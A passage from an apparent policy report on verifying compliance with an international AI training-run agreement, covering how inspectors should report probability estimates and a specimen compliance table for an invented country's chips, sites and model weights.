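As in past treaties, inspectors would supply the evidence and politicians would decide whether it was good enough. Suppose inspectors estimate an 8 percent chance of an undetected large training run. A government that would accept a 10 percent risk stays in the agreement, while one that would accept only 5 percent asks for more access or leaves. If the inspectors had written "adequate" instead of giving the estimate, they would have made that choice for both governments.

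These roles might overlap in an early agreement. Fist and colleagues expect that if governments make a deal before the technology is ready, intelligence agencies will probably have to play a large part in certifying compliance. Publishing the findings separately would then be especially useful, because legislators could see whether the evidence had changed or only the government's willingness to accept risk.

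One objection is that busy readers will look only at the overall judgement, so a good chip count could again make weaker claims seem more credible. Inspectors can reduce this risk by stating the most doubtful assumption in the judgement itself, for example "assuming that the country has no secret chip factory", although some readers will still ignore it.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before the discussion. This would be especially useful on a panel from rival countries. If every Chinese member put the chance of a violation at 2 percent and every American member put it at 15 percent, a panel with equal numbers from each country would average 8.5 percent, which would not be any member's estimate.

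### A specimen report

The table below uses an invented country and invented results, although several figures come from earlier examples. The country's records list 1.35 million H100s, and it has agreed not to carry out undeclared training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Its newest model takes up one terabyte, and inspectors have monitored the training site since April 1, the day training began.

| Category | Claim | Threshold quantity | Detection probability | Estimated gap (range) | Kind of evidence | Confidence | Date |
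| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip stock | At least 98% of recorded chips are at declared sites | 14,600 H100s | 90% per yearly count | 12,000 H100s (95% range: 2,200–21,800) | Physical count and shipping records | High | June 30 |
| Hidden sites | No undeclared site has 40,000 or more H100s | 40,000 H100s | 90% for ordinary sites; not assessable for disguised ones | 15,000 H100s (80% range: 0–80,000) | Satellite images, tips and expert judgement | Low | May 31 |
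| Declared cluster use | At least 99.9% of recorded work matches its description | 0.1% of records | 95% per quarter | No false records found (0–0.1%) | 3,000 random replays | Moderate | June 30 |
| Weight identity | At least 99% of recorded answers come from the approved model | 1% of answers | 95% per quarter | No wrong model found (0–1%) | 299 random cryptographic proofs | High | June 30 |
| Weight custody | No full copy of the newest model has left through monitored cables | One copy | Not tested | 0–972 megabytes | Limits on outgoing data | Moderate | June 30 |
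| Undeclared copies | No secret copies exist of models trained before the agreement | One copy | Not assessable | Not assessable | Interviews; no direct method | None assigned | June 15 |

"Not tested" means a trial could provide a figure, such as having a team try to smuggle data past the monitors. "Not assessable" means the inspectors know of no way to get one. The gaps for chip stock and hidden sites should not be added together, because some of the 12,000 missing chips may be at hidden sites.

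For the overall judgement, inspectors would start with the size of the forbidden run, which would take about 31,000 H100s a full year at the speed Shavit assumed. At most about 21,800 chips are missing, so the country would probably also need smuggled or secretly made chips. The experts' median estimate for hidden sites is 15,000 H100s, and they give a 10 percent chance of more than 80,000. The chance that the country has at least 31,000 hidden chips is therefore between 10 and 50 percent, and even then it might not have used them all for one run.

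Using ICD 203's scale, on which "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, the inspectors might write:

> The country is unlikely to have completed an undeclared training run above 10^27 FLOP in the past year. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends mainly on expert estimates of hidden chips. We make no judgement about secret copies of models trained before the agreement.
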